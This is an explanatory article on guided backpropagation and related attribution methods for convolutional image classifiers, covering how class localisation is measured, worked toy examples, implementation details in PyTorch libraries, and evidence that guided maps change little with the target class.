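# Guided backpropagation and its class-specific variants

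## Attribution maps and how class localisation is measured

Guided backpropagation is a method for showing which parts of an image drive an output of a convolutional neural network, a kind of network used mostly to classify images. Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues proposed it in 2015. The method computes a gradient from one number at the network's output back through the layers to the pixels, removing negative values along the way. In the resulting picture, details such as edges, eyes and fur are sharp. People usually want to know which pixels raised the network's score for one class, such as "dog", and a sharp picture does not necessarily show that. Making the picture depend on the class and highlight the right object has proved much harder than making it sharp, and several groups have modified the method to try to achieve this.

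An attribution map is an image-sized array that gives each pixel a score for its part in one output of the network. The literature has many names for such maps. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, use "attribution map" because some authors reserve "saliency map" for one particular method while others use it for all of them.

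### From one class score back to the pixels

In a convolutional layer of a neural network, small filters (grids of learned weights) slide over the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the values under it by its weights and adds up the products. The output, called a feature map, is large wherever the local pattern matches the filter. An activation function called ReLU then sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Max-pooling shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes the usual convolutional network as a stack of such blocks with fully connected layers on top, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax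 function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The simplest attribution map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They begin with a model for which the answer is obvious. Suppose the score of class $c$ were a linear function of the image $I$:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Then the size of the weight on a pixel would tell us how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels:

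$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients during training, computes the derivatives for every pixel in one backward pass. The network's weights stay fixed, and the pass continues back to the image. A colour image gives three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three to form the plain gradient map.

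A high score in this map means that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot, up or down, not that the pixel's current value raised the logit.

The backward pass follows a fixed rule at each kind of layer. A convolutional layer convolves the incoming gradient with the flipped filter. A max-pooling layer sends the gradient to the position that held the maximum and gives the other positions zero. A ReLU passes on the top gradient (the signal arriving from the layers above) where its input was positive in the forward pass, and sets it to zero everywhere else. This zeroing is the forward mask. For example, if a ReLU received the inputs 3, −1 and 2, and the top gradient is 0.5, 4 and −2, the masked gradient is 0.5, 0 and −2. Guided backpropagation would also set the −2 to zero.

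The target class, which the map is supposed to explain, enters this procedure only at the start of the backward pass, which begins with a 1 at that class's logit and a 0 at every other logit. The forward masks and pooling positions depend only on the image, so they are the same for a "dog" map and a "cat" map. Any difference between the two maps must therefore come from the backward signal.

Attribution maps start from the logit rather than the probability because the probability of "dog" also rises when the logits of other classes fall, so its gradient mixes evidence for dogs with evidence against other classes. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using the logit in a related experiment, in which they synthesised images to maximise a class score. The images were less distinct when they maximised the probability instead.

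### Clear, class-sensitive and class-localising

If a photograph has a dog on the left and a cat on the right, we can compute one map with "dog" as the target class and another with "cat". We might want to know three things about these maps, which discussions of attribution often conflate.

One question is whether the maps are clear, meaning that a person can make out shapes in them. If the maps for two animals' logits both show crisp outlines of both animals, they are clear but don't show which animal goes with which logit. Guided maps raise this worry. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, describe them as "more human-interpretable but less class-sensitive" than the plain gradient map. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, also point out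 that a false explanation may be easier to interpret than an accurate one, and they take this as a reason not to let human judges decide which explanations are better.

A map is class-sensitive if it changes when we change the target class. It is class-localising if its high scores fall on the target class's object and not on other objects. A noisy map can be class-sensitive without being class-localising. Suppose the "dog" map and the "cat" map both scatter bright specks over the whole frame, but at different pixels. The difference between the two maps is large everywhere and their correlation may be close to zero, so by that standard they are extremely class-sensitive. Yet the grass behind the animals has as many specks as the dog does, and neither map picks out an animal. Something close to this happens in practice. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele,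 2022) tested maps on images tiled from several photographs and found that pixel-level gradient-based maps put positive scores outside the right tile nearly as often as inside it.

Correct localisation does show that a map depends on the class, provided we test more than one class in the image. If the "dog" map falls on the dog and the "cat" map falls on the cat, the map has changed with the class. We need to check both because a map that always highlights the dog, perhaps because the dog is larger or has more contrast, would score perfectly if we only asked about dogs.

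A faithful attribution map shows what drove the classifier's output, which may not be the object. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues retell a well-known case in which researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs where the wolves always stood in snow and the huskies never did. The classifier then labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf because of the snow. A faithful map would mark the background here and would fail any test of localisation.

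Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, show that this can happen even when nobody has manipulated the data. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and very little of the ducks' feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a foot. If it is, even a perfect scoring rule, which gives each patch the true probability of "duck" given that patch, would score water above feet. No cut-off could then include the feet in the duck's outline without including the water too.

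So localisation is an imperfect proxy for faithfulness. Researchers use it because they can outline the object but have no independent record of what the network relied on.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). For each object category in a photograph, they compute the category's map and find its highest-scoring pixel. The pixel counts as a hit if it lies on an annotated object of that category, and as a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a category is its fraction of hits, and the final score is the mean accuracy over categories. They allow a margin of 15 pixels around the object to make the comparison between very coarse and fine maps fairer.

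We cannot interpret a pointing score without a baseline. Zhang and colleagues also scored a rule that ignores the network and points at the centre of every image. It reached 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with boxes around the objects, and 27.7% on COCO, a larger set where many images hold several categories. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and large objects are easy to hit. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report scores on a difficult subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The centre rule drops to 42.6% on VOC and 19.4% on COCO for this subset.

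Because the result depends on a single pixel, small conventions matter. Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient maps slightly before looking for the maximum, because these maps are sparse and noisy at the pixel level, and the blur raised the scores a little. Some methods give one score to a whole patch of the image, so hundreds or thousands of pixels share the maximum. The evaluation toolkit Quantus records a hit if *any* of these tied pixels lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that drawing a single pixel at random from the tied set instead removes most of the advantage of two patch-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP.

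A high pointing score does not prove that the rest of the map lies on the object, because only the maximum counts.

### Intersection over union

Intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A predicted box usually passes if it scores above 0.5, the threshold that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, set for the best-known contest in image recognition. If the true box around a dog measures 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 40 pixels too far to the right, they share 60 × 100 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 14,000. The score is 0.43, so the prediction fails. With a shift of 30 pixels, they share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, and the prediction passes with 0.54.

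The usual way to turn an attribution map into a box is to rescale its scores, keep the pixels above a threshold, and draw the tightest box around them. The choice of threshold can decide the result. If it is too low, stray background pixels stretch the box across the image, and if it is too high, the box covers only part of the object, such as a dog's nose. Choe and colleagues found that some localisation papers had set their thresholds by a fixed convention and others by searching over values. When they gave every method its best threshold and the same amount of labelled data for tuning, the five most recent methods showed no major improvement over the 2016 baseline.

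Covering the whole object also raises a map's overlap score, but the pointing game does not require it. In early work, Simonyan and colleagues found that their gradient maps tended to mark the most discriminative part of an object, so they used the strongest pixels only as seeds for a colour-based segmentation and drew the box around the resulting segment.

The two measures can rank the same methods differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method on the same network, a standard one and a contrastive one that subtracts a map for "everything but this class". The contrastive version scored higher in the pointing game on VOC, with 85.1% against 79.3%. But when they drew boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, it failed on 57.0% of the images, against 38.7% for the standard version, because it highlighted only the most distinctive part of the object. Gevaert,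 Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared a wider range of metrics in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* and concluded that different metrics seem to measure different underlying concepts. They add that results on one dataset need not carry over to another.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) notes that overlap measures and the pointing game both assume that a good map should agree with the box a person drew. A high intersection over union therefore does not prove that the object drove the logit.

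### Grid tests

Ordinary photographs often contain one main object, and such images can't show whether a map distinguishes one class from another. A grid test puts several classes in one image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, tiled nine images of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid, ran the network on the whole grid and computed a map for each class. The score is the sum of the positive attribution inside the right tile divided by the sum over the entire grid. If the positive attribution in a "dog" map adds up to 200, and 90 of that lies in the dog's tile, the score is 0.45. The score is 1 when all the positive attribution is in the right tile, and $1/n^2$ when it is spread evenly over an $n \times n$ grid, which is 0.11 for nine tiles and 0.25 for four.

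The test only makes sense if the network recognises each image on its own. Böhle and colleagues therefore used the images that the network classified most confidently. Rao and colleagues, who used 2 × 2 grids, required a confidence of at least 0.99.

A map's shares in the different tiles add up to 1. If the map did not change with the target class, its average score with each tile as the target in turn would therefore be exactly $1/n^2$, however clear the map looked. An average well above this chance level is evidence of class-sensitivity as well as localisation.

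The chance level depends on the layout. Arias-Duart and colleagues define a variant called Focus, in which two of the four tiles show the target class and the other two show different classes. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.5 on this layout, compared with 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid of four classes. They also found that scores tend to be higher when the two target tiles are next to each other.

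An accurate attribution map can still get a low grid score. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog also feed the logit of the other breed, so a map that marks both dogs may be accurate. To rule this out, they built a version called DiFull, in which each tile has its own classification layers and no other tile can influence its logits. Any attribution outside the right tile must then be an error. But the gradient with respect to a disconnected tile is zero by construction, so the gradient-based methods all scored nearly perfectly, and their DiFull scores don't show which of them would separate a dog from a cat in an ordinary network.

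A high grid score also does not prove that the map highlights the right pixels within the tile, because attribution to the sky behind a dog counts as much as attribution to the dog.

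## Guided backpropagation as proposed in 2015

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2015), a paper mainly about whether convolutional networks need max-pooling. They trained networks without max-pooling that classified images about as well as networks with it, and then tried to see what these networks had learned. The existing tool, the deconvnet, needs information that only pooling layers supply, so they developed guided backpropagation to work without it.

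### The deconvnet and its switches

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed the deconvnet to show which pattern in an image makes a particular unit inside a network respond. They run the image forward, choose one unit, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and carry what remains back towards the pixels. At each layer they undo the forward operations in reverse order:

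1. **Unpool.** Max-pooling has no exact inverse. Zeiler and Fergus therefore record the position of each maximum during the forward pass and call these records switches. On the way back, each value goes to the position that its switch gives, and the other positions get zero.
2. **Rectify.** A ReLU sets the negative values of the backward signal to zero.
3. **Filter.** The signal passes through the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

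Zeiler and Fergus justify the rectifying step by noting that feature maps in the forward pass contain no negative values after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map shouldn't contain any either. Their aim was to reconstruct feature maps, and their argument didn't involve whether a unit is evidence for or against a class.

One feature map in the fifth layer responded strongly to image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the deconvnet pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also checked some pictures by sliding a grey square over the photograph. The feature map's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the deconvnet had drawn. This is decent evidence that the deconvnet finds what activates a feature map, but it isn't evidence about the logit of a class, which depends on many feature maps at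 once.

The photograph influences the deconvnet's backward pass only through the switches. The filters are the same for every photograph, and the rectifying step depends only on the backward signal. Without switches, the deconvnet would produce the same pattern for a given unit whatever the photograph contained.

### A network with nothing to unpool

Springenberg and colleagues replaced each max-pooling layer with a convolutional layer whose filters move two positions at a time, which, like max-pooling, halves the width and height of the feature map. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network of this kind misclassified 9.08% of the test images. A comparison network with the same number of convolutional layers plus max-pooling misclassified 9.31%. They then trained a larger version with 12 convolutional layers on ImageNet. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2%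 of the validation images, close to the 40.7% for a well-known earlier network with six times as many parameters.

This network has no switches, so the deconvnet's pictures don't depend on any photograph. In principle, that makes the deconvnet more interesting, because its pictures show what a unit has learned in general. It drew recognisable patterns for the first three layers but failed to produce sharp structure for higher layers.

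Springenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in what the layers respond to. A unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, so a single picture can represent it. A unit in a high layer responds to many different-looking inputs, such as a dog's face from several angles, and no single picture can represent them all. To produce a sensible picture, the backward pass needs a photograph to select one of these inputs, but the deconvnet could use a photograph only through pooling layers, which this network lacked.

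### Three rules for one ReLU

Ordinary backpropagation uses the input image in another way, through masks that record which ReLUs were active in the forward pass. These masks exist whether or not the network has pooling layers.

The two methods are otherwise almost identical. Simonyan and colleagues had already compared them layer by layer and found that the deconvnet's filtering and unpooling steps match ordinary backpropagation exactly. The only real difference is at the ReLU. (The deconvnet also starts from the unit's activation instead of from 1, but this only multiplies the whole picture by a constant.)

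Let $x$ be a ReLU's input in the forward pass and $g$ its top gradient. Write $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a factor that is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The signal that continues downwards is then

$$\text{plain gradient:}\quad \mathbb{1}[x>0]\cdot g$$

$$\text{deconvnet:}\quad \mathbb{1}[g>0]\cdot g$$

$$\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad \mathbb{1}[x>0]\cdot\mathbb{1}[g>0]\cdot g$$

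Four units are enough to tell the rules apart:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU input $x$ | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Top gradient $g$ | −2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Plain gradient | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active, and raising its activation would lower the logit. The plain gradient keeps this negative value, while backward clipping sets it to zero. Unit 2 was inactive, so a small change in its input would not affect the logit, and the plain gradient is zero. The deconvnet still passes on a 3, as if the unit had been active. Guided backpropagation keeps only unit 3, which was active and has a positive top gradient.

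Springenberg and colleagues call the rule guided backpropagation because it adds a guidance signal from the higher layers to ordinary backpropagation. They justify the clipping differently from Zeiler and Fergus. A negative gradient from the layer above belongs to a neuron that decreases the activation they want to visualise, so they block it from flowing further back. They also suggest that the pattern of active ReLUs serves the same function as the switches in the deconvnet.

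Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through each ReLU, but the finished map can still contain negative scores. After the last clipping, at the lowest ReLU, the signal passes through the filters of the first convolutional layer, which usually have some negative weights.

The rule can also be applied to only some of a network's ReLUs. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests two versions, one that changes every ReLU and one that changes only those in the convolutional part, leaving the fully connected layers with their ordinary gradient. Two maps both called "guided backpropagation" may therefore have been computed differently in the layers closest to the logit. The paper also notes that other researchers reinvented the method under the name DeSaliNet.

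### What the 2015 paper showed

The evidence in *Striving for Simplicity* consists of pictures. For the sixth and ninth convolutional layers of the ImageNet network, Springenberg and colleagues took the ten image patches that most activated a filter and used guided backpropagation to visualize each one. For the highest layers, they compared visualizations of the same photographs made with the plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation.

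To make the comparison fair, Springenberg et al. included a deconvnet with switches. After training, they replaced the network's strides of two with 2 × 2 max-pooling so that they could record switches. They reported that guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

They recognised that this set-up might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, because the network was trained without max-pooling and the pooling was only added afterwards. As a control, they repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, a standard ImageNet network trained with max-pooling. The guided maps were again cleaner than the deconvnet pictures, so the lack of max-pooling during training is unlikely to explain the difference in quality on its own.

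Springenberg and colleagues did not score localisation by comparing the maps with boxes around objects, and they did not ask people to rate the maps. Their comparisons for the last convolutional layer and for CaffeNet show four photographs each. We can conclude only that the guided maps look sharper in these examples, which is roughly what the researchers claimed.

The evidence is also limited because "Striving for Simplicity" starts from only the largest activation in the layer for each photograph. In the layer just before the softmax, this is the class with the highest score. Each photograph therefore has a guided map for only one class, and a reader can't check whether a different target class would have given a different map. The aim was to see what excites a unit in a high layer, not to compare classes within one photograph.

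### Why a guided map is not a gradient

Springenberg and colleagues state in a figure caption that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation do not compute a true gradient "but rather an imputed version". We can use a true gradient to predict how the logit responds to a small change in a pixel. We can't rely on a guided map for this, and a network with two input pixels is enough to show how wrong the prediction can be.

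This network is a toy with hand-picked weights. The left pixel has the value 2 and the right pixel has the value 1. Every hidden layer multiplies its two inputs by the matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and applies a ReLU. If the last hidden layer outputs $a_1$ and $a_2$, the cat logit is $a_1-a_2$ and the dog logit is $a_2-a_1$.

With one hidden layer, the outputs are 5 and 4, so the cat logit is 1. If we raise the right pixel from 1 to 2, the outputs become 6 and 6 and the cat logit falls to 0, so the right pixel is evidence against the cat.

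The plain gradient map agrees. The backward pass for "cat" reaches the last hidden layer as (1, −1). All ReLU inputs are positive, so the forward masks let everything through, and multiplying by $M$ gives

$$(2\cdot 1+1\cdot(-1),\;\;1\cdot 1+2\cdot(-1))=(1,-1).$$

The same thing happens at every further layer, so the plain gradient map is (1, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 1) for "dog" at any depth.

Guided backpropagation clips the −1 at the first ReLU it meets, which leaves (1, 0). Multiplying by $M$ gives (2, 1). No negative values remain, so there is nothing more to clip, and each additional layer just multiplies by $M$ again:

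| Hidden layers | Plain gradient, cat | Guided map, cat | Guided map, dog | Right pixel's share of the guided cat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 33% |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 44% |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 48% |

The right pixel is evidence against the cat, but it now has a positive score in the cat map. In the network with one hidden layer, the pixel affects the cat logit by two routes. It raises $a_1$ with weight 1, which raises the logit, and it raises $a_2$ with weight 2, which lowers the logit. The derivative adds the two effects, 1 − 2 = −1. Backward clipping removes the route through $a_2$ and keeps the route through $a_1$, so the score is +1.

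Clipping removes units that count against a class, but it can still leave pixels that hurt the class overall. A pixel usually feeds many units, and such a pixel may feed some that help the class.

The cat and dog maps also become more alike with depth. With $k$ hidden layers, the guided map for "cat" is

$$\left(\frac{3^k+1}{2},\;\frac{3^k-1}{2}\right)$$

and the map for "dog" has the same two numbers in reverse order. The difference between the pixels stays at 1, while their sum triples with every layer. This is because $M$ triples whatever the two positions have in common and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The signal (1, −1) is pure difference, so the plain gradient has nothing for $M$ to triple. Clipping turns it into (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and the common half soon swamps the half that distinguishes cat from dog. With three hidden layers, someone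 who looks at the two maps as pictures would see two almost equally bright pixels both times.

Guided maps also lack the additivity of gradients. In this network, the cat logit is always the negative of the dog logit, so their gradients, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to zero. The guided maps for one hidden layer add up to (3, 3). Subtracting one guided map from another is therefore not the same as computing a guided map for the difference between two logits.

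The toy example is an extreme case because all its hidden weights are positive. Trained filters mix positive and negative weights, so negative values reappear and are clipped again at each layer, and many forward masks are closed. The example proves that the rule can make the maps for two opposite classes converge, but not how far they converge in a trained network. Determining that requires either a theorem about convergence or a test that starts from different logits for the same photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel later supplied both.

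### A feature that always gets zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, asked which conditions any attribution method should satisfy, then looked for small networks in which a method violates them. One condition, sensitivity, applies when an input and a baseline (a neutral reference input, such as a black image) differ in a single feature and the network gives them different outputs. That feature must then get a non-zero attribution.

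Their counterexample for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation is a network with two inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is 3, the output is 2 for $x_2=0$, 1 for $x_2=1$ and 0 for $x_2=2$, so it depends on $x_2$. But the minus sign in front of $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ makes the top gradient at this ReLU negative, and backward clipping sets it to zero. Both methods therefore give $x_2$ an attribution of zero for every input.

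Published descriptions differ on the reason for the failure. In the body of their paper, Sundararajan and colleagues attribute it to the forward mask, which blocks the signal at any ReLU that was off in the forward pass. However, the deconvnet has no forward mask, and the counterexample in their appendix depends entirely on backward clipping. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, similarly describes both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as ordinary backpropagation with some additional suppression of gradients, which is accurate only for guided backpropagation.

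The plain gradient breaks the sensitivity condition as well. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output differs from its value at the baseline $x=0$. Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by averaging the plain gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplying the average by the change in the feature. Breaking the condition thus doesn't by itself make guided backpropagation worse than the plain gradient.

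Guided backpropagation doesn't reliably show what raised the output and ignore what lowered it. If it did, I think the zero for $x_2$ would be reasonable when we only want to know what raised the output. But in the two-pixel network, a pixel that lowers the cat logit gets a positive score. And in the function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output, yet the gradient arriving at the ReLU from above is −1, so the guided rule clips it. The guided attribution is therefore zero for every $x$, including the range where the plain gradient is 1. Here $x$ raises the output by shrinking a term that is subtracted from it, and a rule that clips negative gradients at every ReLU can't represent that effect.

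### Overriding the backward step in software

The rule has stayed popular partly because it is easy to implement. Neural network libraries such as PyTorch already compute gradients, so a programmer only has to change the gradient computation at the ReLUs.

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, does this with hooks, which are functions that run when the backward pass reaches a given part of the network. For guided backpropagation, the hook receives the gradient after the forward mask and sets negative values to zero. In the four-unit example, it receives (−2, 0, 5, 0) and returns (0, 0, 5, 0). For the deconvnet, the hook does the same to the unmasked gradient, turning (−2, 3, 5, −1) into (0, 3, 5, 0). The two implementations are otherwise the same, and Captum removes the hooks when the map is finished.

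TorchRay, another PyTorch library, temporarily replaces the ReLU function with its own version. The replacement computes the same output in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it applies the forward mask and then the clipping. The TorchRay documentation calls the results "pseudo-gradients", which helps distinguish them from ordinary gradients, since PyTorch stores both in the same place.

In PyTorch, a ReLU can be a module, which is a separate component of the network, or a function call in the code for the forward pass. The predictions are identical, but Captum attaches its hooks only to modules. If a ReLU is a function call, the ordinary gradient passes through it unclipped, and guided backpropagation "will not work appropriately", according to Captum's FAQ.

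This kind of mistake is hard to notice because Captum's code doesn't check whether it found any ReLU modules. If a network contains none, the user gets the plain gradient, which has the right size and plausible values. If a network implements some ReLUs as modules and others as function calls, the result is a hybrid of guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. Users can check by also computing the plain gradient and confirming that the two maps differ. TorchRay avoids this problem because it swaps the function itself.

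### Networks without ReLU

The same silent failure occurs when a network uses a different activation function. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* says that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet "can be applied generically", even though they were proposed for convolutional networks. This is true in that the code will run. TorchRay's documentation is more careful, warning that leaving backpropagation unchanged may be inappropriate for new kinds of layers, and that the deconvnet may need further modifications in networks with other activation functions.

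It is easy to obtain a "guided" result from a network in which the guided rule never applied, as happened to a user in the PyTorch forum thread *GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*. The user applied Captum's Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a coarser class map, to photographs of skin lesions and got an uninformative picture. The network, EfficientNet, uses the Swish activation function and contains no ReLU modules. The user first swapped in ReLUs without retraining, which produced a black square, and then retrained the network with ReLUs, which gave a result much like the original. Part of the trouble was the plotting code, which expected values between 0 and 1, while the map's values ran from −0.39 to 0.27, so the comparison between Swish and ReLU isn't informative.

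Could we simply clip negative gradients at a Swish too? We could, but there is more than one way to do it. Swish, also called SiLU, is the function $\phi(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Backpropagation multiplies the top gradient by the derivative

$$\phi'(z)=\sigma(z)+z\,\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)).$$

The derivative of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so clipping negative values before or after multiplying by it gives the same result. The order matters for Swish, whose derivative can be negative. At $z=-2$ the derivative is about −0.09, so a top gradient of −1 becomes +0.09 if we clip after multiplying, but 0 if we clip first. A top gradient of +1 becomes 0 if we clip after multiplying, but −0.09 if we clip first. The 2015 paper gives no reason to prefer either order.

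Smooth activation functions such as Swish also lack a clear equivalent of the forward mask. When its input is negative, a ReLU passes nothing back, whereas a Swish usually passes back a small signal. The attribution method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) handles this with a separate backward rule for each activation function. It replaces the derivative of Swish with the factor $\sigma(z/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how gradually the factor rises from 0 to 1. For GELU, another smooth activation function, it uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of $\sigma$. These factors are never negative, so they can weaken the backward signal but can't reverse its sign. The method isn't a version of guided backpropagation because it doesn't clip negative signals, but a guided rule for these networks would need a similar decision about which units count as active.

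## What happens to the map when the target class is changed

Springenberg and colleagues showed only one guided map per photograph, so their maps could not be compared across targets. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) kept the photograph fixed, started from different neurons, and found that the map barely changed. Two years later, Nie, Zhang and Patel tested different class logits and suggested that the map changes little because guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the photograph.

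### Starting from a different neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi treat the plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as three ways to run a network in reverse. They call the plain gradient SaliNet, and they call guided backpropagation DeSaliNet because it combines what the deconvnet and SaliNet do at a ReLU.

A reversed network takes as input a starting signal, which usually selects a single neuron, and a record from the forward pass, which consists of the forward masks and pooling switches. If the output describes the chosen neuron, it should change when we change the starting signal and keep the record the same.

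Mahendran and Vedaldi tried this on AlexNet with a photograph of a house. In both the last pooling layer and the layer of class logits, they started in turn from the most active neuron, a random neuron whose picture wasn't blank, and a random non-negative mixture of all the layer's neurons. For each of the three methods, the three starting signals gave nearly the same picture, especially in the logit layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the picture depends mainly on the record.

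This undermines a common way of reading deconvnet pictures. Zeiler and Fergus chose photographs that strongly excite a neuron and then visualised the neuron on them. The photographs already show what the neuron responds to, so the pictures would look convincing even if the choice of neuron had no effect on them.

The record contains a lot of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the first network's output and parts of the record. When they supplied both masks and switches, the reconstruction error was 46% lower than with masks alone and 15% lower than with switches alone. They compare the record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phases determine where the waves line up, and the amplitudes are the waves' strengths. If we keep the phases and replace the amplitudes with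 random numbers, we can still recognise the edges in the image. Masks and switches similarly store where a network responded, but not how strongly.

They also compared eight combinations of backward rules for ReLUs and pooling layers. Only the combinations with backward clipping recovered the image's edges. The forward masks made these edges much sharper, while the switches helped only slightly.

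### Finding an object without knowing its class

Guided maps tend to highlight the main object in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the foreground object. They computed a map from the most active logit and passed it to GrabCut, an algorithm that separates foreground from background using a rough hint. The table gives the average intersection over union, in per cent, between the resulting regions and the hand-drawn outlines.

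| Map given to GrabCut | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 48.16 |

A fixed blob in the middle of every image scored 46.27, and an earlier method trained on annotated boxes and outlines scored 57.3. Guided maps therefore carry information about where the object is, while deconvnet maps do little better than the blob. The guided maps are much sharper than the plain gradient but scored no better. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better with diffuse maps, because a map that marks only an object's boundary can leave holes in the middle.

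The photographs came from 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned. For the other 230, the networks had no logit for the object's category, so the backward pass had to start from another class's logit. The maps still led GrabCut to the object often enough for the results to come close to the earlier method's. This fits the neuron test's result that the map marks whatever object stands out in the forward pass, and that we can't direct it to a different object by choosing another logit.

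### Three logits for one cat

Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 to compute maps of a photograph of a tabby cat for the highest logit and for two logits picked at random (482 and 560). The plain gradient map was noisy and changed greatly between logits. The guided maps looked like clean drawings of the cat with some of the background missing, and they were almost the same for all three logits. The deconvnet maps were also nearly constant, but had an odd texture laid over them. Photographs of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff gave similar results, as did the tabby in ResNet-50, a deeper network with a different design.

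The two papers agree about guided backpropagation but disagree about the plain gradient, which barely changed with the target class in Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments. The papers used different networks, and the disagreement may also depend on what each group looked at. A plain gradient map looks like a fuzzy cloud over the main object, so two maps can cover the same area and look alike at a glance even when their individual pixel values are quite different. Neither paper tests this explanation.

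Nie and colleagues then measured how much the maps differed instead of comparing them by eye. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two logits at random, computed a map for each, and took the $\ell_2$ distance between the maps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

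The test compared randomly chosen pairs of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a pair includes the photograph's own label about once in 500 photographs. Almost every comparison was between two classes that the photograph didn't show. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a map can separate a dog from a cat when both are present.

A large distance is also easy to get. If we scale all maps to length 1, two maps that highlight entirely separate objects are $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ apart, and two maps of independent random noise are about the same distance apart. Nie and colleagues also found a large distance for the plain gradient in a VGG-16 with random weights, which had learned no classes. So the test doesn't support their further claim that the plain gradient highlights the pixels that matter for a class.

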